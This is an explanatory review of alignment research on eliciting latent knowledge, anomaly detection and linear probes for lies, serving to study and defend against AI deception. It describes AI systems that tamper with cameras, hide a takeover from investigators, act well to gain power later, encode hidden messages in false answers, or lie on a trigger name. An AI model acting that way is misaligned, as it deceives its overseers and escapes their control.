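This route began with ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection. In his introduction to an interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described it as detecting strange things inside neural networks, in the hope of getting a warning before an AI turns on its operators. In the vault example, developers would collect many cases where they are confident the diamond stayed safe. They would then look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond in those cases. That explanation should involve the diamond staying where it is. If a new plan produces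 the same picture by covering the lens, the old explanation no longer fits, and a gate can hold the plan.

The gate only has to detect that the reason for the picture has changed, so unlike an honest reporter, it doesn't require anyone to translate the AI's concepts or teach the AI to answer questions.

Harmless changes can also trigger the detector. If the vault stops a robber with a device that none of the earlier cases involved, the diamond is safe for a new reason. A strict detector would hold back many good plans like this one, while a loose one might let some kinds of tampering through. The detector might also miss an AI that has behaved well all along in order to gain power later, because when such an AI finally acts against its operators, it is arguably doing so for the same reason as before.

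The method also needs a precise account of what an explanation is. Filan and Xu discussed a paper on the "presumption of independence", which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, if two events each happen 10% of the time, a sensible first guess is that both happen 1% of the time, and that guess can be revised if someone finds a connection. Xu and his co-authors wanted to give such reasoning a mathematical form that could apply to neural networks.

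### Where ARC stood in 2026

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center said on its website that its current goal was to understand networks' outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running a network on many inputs and counting how often it produces a given output. An explanation should let someone calculate the same figure more efficiently from the network's internal workings. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, one to ten people work on this full-time.

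Christiano has since returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then train the model against those predictions. This could reveal a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

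He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. He presents the work as a backup in case existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

ARC is a long way from explaining a large model. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks. He said that explaining the tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. One of them has 432 adjustable numbers, while he describes frontier models as having trillions.

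Operators would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, since even a successful explanation would not include the statement "the model is trying to take over". Christiano expects this probability to jump when a model begins a takeover attempt, so operators could use it in a threshold gate.

The gate would fail if the AI could also hide the evidence from investigators. Because the question is about what people would observe, a human simulator could answer it correctly and still fail to report the takeover. The SmartVault posed the same difficulty in 2021. Christiano acknowledges the problem and suggests asking what a large investigation would find if people shut down all the AIs at the most revealing moment, but he calls even this far from foolproof. He says ARC will eventually have to work out how to ask about the causes of people's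 observations.

### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some of a network's behaviour has no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what people write, and ARC has to accept this as a basic fact. But if an explanation can also treat "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a basic fact, it will not reveal when a model is only pretending to be nice. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could allow the first kind of basic fact and rule out the second.

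Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs a line. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. It accepts basic facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers the simplest ones. The fact about Obama takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. An explanation built from simple facts would therefore not start from that claim.

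This reply gives ARC a clearer but harder target, as Christiano recognizes. It is also untested, because ARC is postponing work on facts about the outside world until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher had agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method would have to deal with such facts.

Matolcsi also asked what happens if the vault's AI builds another AI or hires people to do the work. An explanation might then depend on these helpers pursuing the goals they were given, without showing whether they use legitimate means. Christiano agreed that ARC's approach offers no guarantee about AIs that another AI builds.

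A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme to test and improve the assumptions researchers make when analysing a model. The reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began.

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that even a complete explanation of the network's computation would be enough. Whether an AI has served someone's intentions depends on what the person meant, what they were mistaken about and who else was affected, and the computation does not settle any of this. The objection is strong against attempts to read "aligned" or "misaligned" directly from a network. It is weaker against the narrow questions ARC started with, such as whether the diamond is in the room, because their answers do not depend on what anyone intended.

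## Is an honest reporter simpler or harder to obtain than the AI itself?

When people call an honest reporter simple, they may be comparing it with a dishonest reporter that does equally well in training, or with the AI it reports on. Comparing it with the dishonest reporter helps to predict which of them training will produce. Comparing it with the AI shows whether developers would have the resources to build an honest reporter. An honest reporter could be much simpler than the AI and still be more complicated than a dishonest one.

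### Why better feedback is not enough

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can check them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can grade answers about those measurements. But nobody measured the sunshine, so the reward for an answer about sunshine can depend only on what the developers infer from the measurements. An AI that predicts their inference therefore gets at least as much reward as one that reports its own best estimate.

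Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that considers only an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They say that this also applies to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong, and it does not rule out methods that choose between reporters by how they work out their answers.

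Christiano and colleagues had explored such methods in 2021. They proposed training the reporter to minimize

total = E + λP

where E is the error in its answers, P is a penalty that depends on its internal structure or computation, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, E is the same for both, and training should favour the one with the lower P. The researchers looked for a penalty that would always be lower for the direct translator. They tried five and found a counterexample to each.

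### Penalizing description complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think the world works and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator only has to specify what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor. It can leave out how the concepts affect one another, so it might take less information to describe. Developers could increase this advantage by training a reporter for a single question. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

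The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size however the predictor works, but the translation may get longer. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, longer if it uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or physical fields.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. The direct translator takes 20,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and people's. With 10 layers, the translator takes 200,000 bits, so a penalty on complexity strongly favours it. At 50 layers the two are equally complex, and with more layers the penalty favours the simulator.

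If the reporter answers only one question and each layer adds 1,000 bits instead of 20,000, the reversal comes at 1,000 layers. Narrowing the question therefore only postpones the problem. Christiano and colleagues admit that the number of layers of physics is limited, because the physical world has limited complexity. But they expect that other mismatches between human and AI concepts could also make the translation longer, and they think the translation may already be complex for existing neural networks.

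The simulator's fixed size is also an assumption. If the predictor already contains a detailed model of people, the simulator can use that model and may need far fewer than 1,000,000 bits of its own. The reversal would then come much earlier. But if AI assistants teach the people who label the data, the simulator has to reproduce what those people have learned. Its size would then grow with the predictor's abilities, at least until people reached the limit of what they could understand.

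### What a few wrong labels do

The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. Wrong labels favour the human simulator, which copies them, and this advantage can be measured in bits. A reporter's loss on each label is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that label. A translator that is 99.9% sure of the truth gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, so its loss on that label is about 10 bits. The simulator confidently predicts the wrong label, so its loss is almost zero.

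At 50 layers, where the two reporters are otherwise equal, five wrong labels would be enough to favour the simulator. The table shows the totals for λ = 1, first with no wrong labels and then with 20,000.

| Layers of abstraction | Direct translator, no wrong labels | Direct translator, 20,000 wrong labels | Human simulator, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 bits | 400,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
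| 40 | 800,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 45 | 900,000 bits | 1,100,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 60 | 1,200,000 bits | 1,400,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

With 20,000 wrong labels, the reversal happens at 40 layers instead of 50. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, a dataset of 20 million labels contains that many mistakes. Collecting more data of the same quality makes the problem worse, because the number of mistakes grows while the complexity penalty stays the same. With 100 million labels, the mistakes alone would add about 1,000,000 bits to the translator's penalty, and it would lose however simple it was.

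Developers could raise λ so that the mistakes count for less. That would move the reversal back towards 50 layers but never past it, because above 50 layers the simulator has the lower penalty.

### Penalizing computation

Developers could instead penalize the amount of processing the reporter does. For each question, the human simulator has to work through the human model to infer what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas the direct translator may only need to look up a few values.

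This advantage could also disappear as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ variables. If the translator had to process even 1% of them to answer one question, at one operation per variable, it would need 10¹¹ operations. A simulator that could answer the question in 10¹⁰ operations would need less computation.

But the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about the robber and the camera. The simulator has to work out what a person who knew none of this would believe, so it must repeat much of the reasoning using the human model.

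Reusing the predictor's inference gives an honest translator its best chance under this penalty, because the advantage might grow as the AI does. A larger predictor does more inference for the translator to reuse. Perfect inference in the human model would take an impossible amount of computation, so a simulator that tries to reason as well as it can could always do more work.

The counterexample is a set of training questions that require little inference. The simulator can answer them all with a fixed amount of computation, and the translator will need more than that if the predictor is large enough. Adding hard questions helps only if the predictor has solved them. For example, a simulator would struggle to decrypt a message, but the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either, so the translator would have no answer to look up.

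Developers would need questions that people can label correctly and that the simulator cannot answer without a lot of computation, but whose answers the predictor has already computed. They would also need to ensure that no other shortcut would save the simulator more time than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a set of questions exists, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the one for the complexity penalty.

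### Looking for signs of simulation

Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor produces its forecast footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage is suspicious. A direct translator should be able to use earlier results, such as where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues suggested letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

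Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in its place, and the picture later tears in view of the camera. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the picture tears, because that determines what the owner will believe.

The order can also favour the simulator. A skilled robber might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it is certain that either the diamond is safe or the owner will think so can therefore finish before an honest one. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty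 may favour it.

Christiano and colleagues also tried penalizing a reporter for working with too many predictors. The penalty would be the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter's answers look plausible. A direct translator that checks whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal would produce nonsense if another predictor used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

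A human simulator could reduce this penalty to its minimum by storing a description of its own predictor and deliberately giving nonsense answers when attached to any other, so that it works with only one predictor. Storing the description would make it more complex, but perhaps not by much. A predictor that models the room atom by atom could have a huge number of variables and still need only a short description, because every atom follows the same laws. The direct translator would still need a long list of rules for finding people and diamonds among the atoms.

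The last of the five penalties is for inconsistency between answers. People might compare two break-ins that differ only in a small detail that makes the tampering visible in one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it may be describing what people can see. Developers could pick the cases at random, so the reporter would not know in advance which answers had to fit together. Giving consistent false answers might then take more computation than telling the truth.

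A dishonest reporter could still learn to give answers that are consistent by the standards people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also thought the effort of cheating might depend mostly on the human model, in which case honesty would again take more effort than cheating once the predictor was large enough. They described this argument as far from conclusive, and thought some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

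Each of the five counterexamples shows how its penalty could fail, but they rely on different assumptions, and some are more damaging than others. The complexity counterexample requires a long translation, while the one about storing a description of the predictor requires a predictor that is short to describe. Christiano and colleagues hoped to combine penalties so that no single counterexample would defeat them all. By the end of their report, they were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental obstacle.

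### What the 2022 prize added

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, and the organisation found new counterexamples to the winning proposals too.

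One popular family of proposals rewards the reporter if its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. A human simulator's answers leave out what the predictor knows about hidden events, so they should be less useful than a direct translator's.

But a reporter can also convey information through false answers. It might use its choice of words as a code, though developers could prevent that by allowing only "yes" or "no". Even then, the answers to ten questions that nobody can check could encode any of 1,024 messages. The reporter could use invented answers about the far side of the moon to pass the second AI information about the predictor's activations. Developers could leave out irrelevant questions, but some relevant ones can't be checked either, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reward therefore measures how much information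 the answers carry, whether or not they are true.

Other proposals start with a simple predictor and make it more powerful in small steps. At each step, developers adapt the previous reporter and penalize the size of the change. Direct translation may be the easiest method for the first predictor, and developers hope that keeping the reporter honest will always take a smaller change than making it dishonest. The Alignment Research Center connected this hope to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early tends to stay honest.

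The invented numbers show why this is attractive. If each new predictor adds one layer of abstraction, updating the translator takes 20,000 bits, while replacing it with a human simulator takes 1,000,000. The translator would remain in use well beyond 50 layers because each update only has to handle one new layer.

This fails if a predictor develops a different way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, it might go from tracking moving objects to tracking individual cells, with no useful stage in between. At first, it might rely on the cells for only a small part of its forecast, but the reporter would still need a complete new translation to describe them honestly. If that translation spans 60 layers, it takes 1,200,000 bits, and adding a human simulator for the new method takes fewer. The reporter could then report some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and simulate a human for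 the rest, and operators who had tested it only on the older method would not notice.

### Settling which reporter training produces

A proof would have to specify a class of predictors and a penalty, then show that every reporter that conceals known tampering has a higher total than some honest reporter, even with a realistic number of wrong labels. A convincing negative result would be a plausible predictor for which some dishonest reporter has a lower total than every honest one, under any penalty that developers could use in practice. Christiano and colleagues did not think anyone had produced a clean example of this difficulty.

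Researchers could also look for the reversal in a simulated vault, where they would know the diamond's location even when the footage was a perfect fake. They could train predictors of increasing size, train reporters with each penalty on labels from people who see only the footage, and test the reporters on the perfect fakes. A direct translator would report the thefts that the predictor had detected, while a human simulator would report almost none. Researchers could repeat the test with different numbers of wrong labels.

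If honest reporting became rarer as the predictors grew, that would be evidence for the complexity or computation counterexample. If it stayed common across a wide range of sizes, that would strengthen the case for a safeguard that is easy to obtain. The result might still not carry over to real footage. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to proposals to train reporters in simulation, because a reporter that translates honestly there need not do so in the real world.

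### The reporter and the AI it reports on

Even if training favours the direct translator, it may take too much computation to be practical. Christiano and colleagues therefore compared any solution with the AI that developers would otherwise build. The modified AI must be able to answer questions after doing its original task. It must take a similar amount of computation to train and run in a similar time, though they did not put a number on "similar". It must also do the task about as well, and must not give an answer that it clearly knows is worse than another.

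In the example with 60 layers, the direct translator takes 1,200,000 bits, which is more than the simulator takes. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, the translator is only about a millionth of its size. An honest reporter can therefore be much simpler than the AI even when a preference for simplicity selects a dishonest one.

The deployed probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that reading activations can take very little computation, but their engineers already knew which concepts to look for. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski considered the general case in a discussion of ARC's report, and wrote that the problem would be intractable if the correct translation could be arbitrarily complex. He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that any training run can produce only reporters up to some level of complexity, and the correct one might exceed it.

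Christiano replied that the translator may grow without limit as the predictor does, but perhaps not in relation to the predictor. For example, it might always have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. He hoped for a bound of roughly this form:

complexity of reporter ≤ complexity of predictor + a term for the human's model

He based this on ARC's informal account of knowledge, in which the predictor knows a fact only if its computation uses the fact to make better forecasts. The reporter should then be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus whatever is needed to express the answer in human terms. Demski explained that he had taken ARC's phrase "arbitrarily complex" to mean complex relative to the predictor. The exchange cleared up the misunderstanding but did not produce a proof.

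Demski had suggested another way to decide what the predictor knows. A fact would count if a program could extract it from the predictor's computation, with

K + log T < L

where K is the length of the program, T is how long it takes to run and L is a chosen limit. Suppose L is 250. A 200-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, scores 220, so the fact counts as known. If the information is encrypted and extracting it takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the score is 328 and the fact does not count. Demski compared this to owning an encrypted book about a sorting method, which is no help to a programmer who needs to sort something.

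Such a definition limits the computation needed to run the translation but not the computation needed to find it, as Demski recognized. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible programs of 200 bits, far too many to try one by one.

### When the bound might not hold

A later critic argued that Christiano's bound holds only for information that the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without calculating whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to do that calculation. This one is easy, but people can always ask questions that require longer calculations, so no fixed limit could cover them all.

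The critic also objected to the definition of knowledge behind the bound. Once the predictor has inferred that a screen covers the camera, events behind the screen may no longer affect its forecasts. By Christiano's definition, the predictor then doesn't "know" about those events even if it still represents them, so the bound does not cover a reporter that describes them.

These objections are weaker against a threshold gate than against a reporter that must answer every question. The vault's owner could choose a short list of questions in advance, and a warning about the screen would be enough to stop a plan. The critic accepted that splitting a particular question into smaller ones until each is easy can bound the complexity of answering it. But developers who limited the translator's complexity would still not know which of the remaining reporters is honest.

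The bound is also weak for ARC's purpose. It allows a reporter as complex as the predictor itself, which could roughly double the size of the system. To show that the reporter adds little to the system's size, developers would need a result closer to Christiano's hypothetical 0.1%.

### Making honesty "pay for itself"

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had suggested a way for an honest reporter to add almost nothing to the total description length. He imagined an AI whose model of the world takes N bits, with N about a trillion. Rules for translating that model into honest answers take another 10,000 bits. But the model already includes people, so looking up what a person would say takes only 1,000 bits. Simply selecting the shorter description would therefore produce a reporter that imitates human answers, at N + 1,000 bits, instead of an honest one, at N + 10,000.

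Christiano noticed that the honest version describes human language twice. The translation rules contain the meanings of words, and the model of people has to include how they use those words. If the AI had the translation rules first, it should need less additional information to describe the people, and this reduction would offset the 10,000 bits used for honesty.

His proposed training method would fill in the AI in two stages. The first would supply both ways of answering, for 11,000 bits, and half of the world model, without the facts about how people answer questions. The second would supply the rest, on the condition that both ways of answering agree on the training questions. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

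(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which is the same as for imitation. This would remove the disadvantage of honesty without giving it an advantage. Christiano hoped to get the advantage from a more careful labelling process that catches some human mistakes, and to use only labels in which people were very confident. He did not expect the details of the proposal to survive.

### The problems Hubinger found

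The researcher Evan Hubinger worked through the proposal with Christiano and described the results in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Some of the difficulties come from how the method divides the AI into two stages. Under some measures of complexity, certain parts add less complexity in one stage than in the other, so the division itself might give a dishonest model an advantage. Hubinger thought developers might avoid this by using networks that can grow during training, with a fixed penalty for each addition.

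The savings may also overlap. A dishonest model could require the AI's picture of the world to be logically consistent, which would reduce the number of bits needed to describe that picture. An honest model could impose the same requirement and add the condition that the two ways of answering agree. Suppose, for illustration, that this agreement was expected to save 10,000 bits, but consistency alone already saves 4,000 of them. The agreement then saves only 6,000 more, and honesty takes 4,000 more bits than imitation. Hubinger could not show that the savings would add up as the proposal needs.

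Testing agreement on the training data creates a worse problem. If a model can save bits by satisfying a condition on those data, it can use a more useful condition than agreement. For example, it might require that one part of every input be predictable from the rest, and so gain much of its knowledge of the world without using bits to specify it. Honest answering might then save few additional bits.

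To prevent this, Hubinger considered testing agreement on every possible input instead. People would not understand many of those inputs, so the test would have to skip questions that a person could not be expected to answer. This exception created a new loophole, which he called "rocks for brains". The AI could model people as understanding nothing, and the test would then skip every question. Agreement saves bits only if few models of people would pass the test, and this very simple model passes automatically. Hubinger considered the problem basically fatal to this version of the proposal.

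He found another loophole in rare events. For example, it might take many bits to describe how people would answer questions after living for a million years. A model could leave out those bits by assuming that people never choose to live that long, and still make no mistakes on its training data.

One repair Hubinger suggested was to limit the test to basic facts about the world, if developers could identify such facts without using the AI's model of people. Another was to change how the method compares the two sets of answers, which would reduce the advantage of avoiding rare events, though perhaps not eliminate it. He remained optimistic about the search for new training methods because he thought researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities.

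His analysis shows how hard it is to make the idea work even on paper, with numbers chosen to suit it. It does not rule out that honest answering could save enough complexity elsewhere to offset what it adds. All the versions he examined got their savings from the agreement between honest and imitated answers, and a different source of savings might avoid these loopholes.

### Measuring what honesty costs

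To settle the comparison with the AI, a proof would have to show that an honest reporter for a stated set of questions adds only a small, fixed fraction to the compute needed to train and run the predictor. The total would have to include the compute needed to find the right translation, which Christiano's bound leaves out. If someone instead proved that finding the translation must take far more compute than training the predictor, ARC's requirement would be impossible to meet for that kind of predictor.

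Researchers could use the simulated vault again to measure, for each size of predictor, the least extra computation needed to produce a reporter with, say, 99% accuracy on thefts that the predictor has detected and people cannot see. If this stayed near 1% of the predictor's own computation while the predictor grew a thousandfold, an honest reporter would look practical. If it rose from 1% to 5% and then to 25%, the reporter would soon require more computation than the AI.

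To measure how hard an honest reporter is to obtain, researchers would have to count the failed training runs and the work of preparing labels, since these may account for most of the effort. They would also have to choose the reporter without using the hidden answers. If they tried 1,000 reporters and kept the one that did best on the hidden thefts, they would have used information that the owner of a real vault does not have.

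## Evidence from reading beliefs in internal activations

A probe can reveal a hidden theft to the vault's owner only if the AI has a belief about the diamond and the probe can detect that belief in the AI's activations.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines an AI as believing something to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. For example, if a security robot stops searching the vault and starts searching the getaway car, it makes sense to say the robot believes the diamond has left the building.

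This definition does not require any particular pattern in the activations. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program's search may find each one separately, without any part of the program having to represent "discovered attack". A probe would then have nothing to read. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that an AI can behave as if it had a belief without storing that belief where a probe could easily read it.

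### Training and applying a linear probe

A probe for lies has the same form as the one for tampering with the vault's camera, but researchers train it on activations from answers that they have labelled truthful or deceptive:

P(deceptive | a) = σ(w·a + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the probe's estimate, and y is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for a truthful one. If the probe gives a lie a probability of 0.9, its penalty is about 0.1. If it gives the lie a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The model's own weights stay as they are. A simpler method averages the activations for the lies, averages them for the truthful answers, and uses the difference between the two averages as w.

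Every token in an answer has its own activations, so researchers also have to choose how to combine them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) averages the activations over the whole answer before applying the probe. Other researchers score each token and keep the highest score, which may suit a lie that is only a few words of a long report.

The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means the probe usually gives the truthful answer the higher score.

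### Searching for truth without labels

Nobody can correctly label a theft that fooled everyone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find a model's representation of truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It runs both through the model and adjusts the activations so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes

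L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

Burns and colleagues tested this on ten sets of questions. On average, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy on that model. Most of the other models were unaffected, so there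 is fairly limited evidence that the probe can distinguish what a model knows from what it outputs.

The method also sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues suggested a way to work this out, but in their main tests they used whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe would have no information about the answer. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes.

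Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training does find. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, contrast-consistent search learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

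In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review. Her opinion was random, but the probes learned to predict it and did poorly at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. The activations still contained information about whether each review was positive, but the method missed it because Alice's opinion was more prominent. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

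A probe that reports Alice's opinion makes the same kind of mistake as ARC's human simulator, because it finds what somebody thinks instead of what the model has worked out. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have this problem too. Levinstein and Herrmann published *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* in the same year. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of several warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

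### Probes trained on labelled lies

Probes trained on labelled lies have done much better in some tests. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used them to detect strategic deception, in which an AI tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. In one of their settings, a model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss later asks whether it had inside information. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the 2025 probes on a 70-billion-parameter model.

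Those results came from a few settings, and an operator would need a probe that also works on lies nobody anticipated. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark for testing this, with lies that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its datasets to test the model Mistral Small 3.1. They trained probes on other examples of lying, including 1,000 from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and read the activations one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the network.

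The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half. That probe reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Linear probe, early layer | Linear probe, deeper layer | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
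| Whether it knows the user's gender, which its training told it to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The right answer to a test question, when the answer might help someone do harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations differ between the honest and deceptive cases in every dataset. But a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use any difference, including one unrelated to lying. The other columns match the operator's situation more closely, and there the probe was useful only for lies about identity.

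The probe's result in the bottom row is much worse than guessing. At the usual threshold, it caught at most 1% of these lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. They also point out that the training examples were very different from the test, which probably contributed. The probe may also have learned to associate cautious or unhelpful answers with honesty. Reversing the probe would raise the AUROC to about 0.87, but the operator would have to know which kind of lie to expect.

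More complicated probes did not solve the problem. The probes trained on other lies scored between 0.41 and 0.48 on average across the four datasets and two depths. Splitting the activations of another model, Gemma 2, into more interpretable features gave about the same accuracy as using the raw activations. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best choice for any dataset. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, so the small differences between probe designs may mean little, but the failure to transfer is large.

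### Why reliable labels are hard to get

Deception is harder to label than the unsafe answers that OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 look for, because researchers also have to know what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence.

One difficulty is that something can mislead others without planning to. A stick insect fools predators because of the shape of its body, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may have learned only that whining gets the door open. An experimenter can test this by having the dog's owner look sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is more likely to be acting out of habit.

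Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably reacting to the name as it was trained to, rather than choosing to deceive. A probe that catches its wrong answers may have learned to recognize the effect of the name, and could miss an AI that decides for itself when to mislead people.

Role play causes a different problem. One prompt in MASK, an honesty test that xAI uses in its risk management framework, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it in a reply written like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this one, it often named AI researchers, including safety researchers.

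A model that treats the prompts as fiction is like a novelist writing dialogue for a liar, who isn't deceiving the reader. A probe trained on the model's replies may therefore learn to detect fiction instead of deception. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model about a prompt may make it more likely to notice that the scene is artificial.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept answering "I am Qwen" under ordinary questioning, although it readily dropped the roles from MASK when asked to stop. Instructing it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, the answer was honest, and a researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew its real identity would mislabel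 it as a lie.

This experiment was based on the identity part of *Liars' Bench*, where Moustafa and colleagues' probe had its best results. Some of the labels in that part may have the same fault, though the two experiments used different models and prompts. Researchers should check those labels before counting 0.84 as success at detecting lies.

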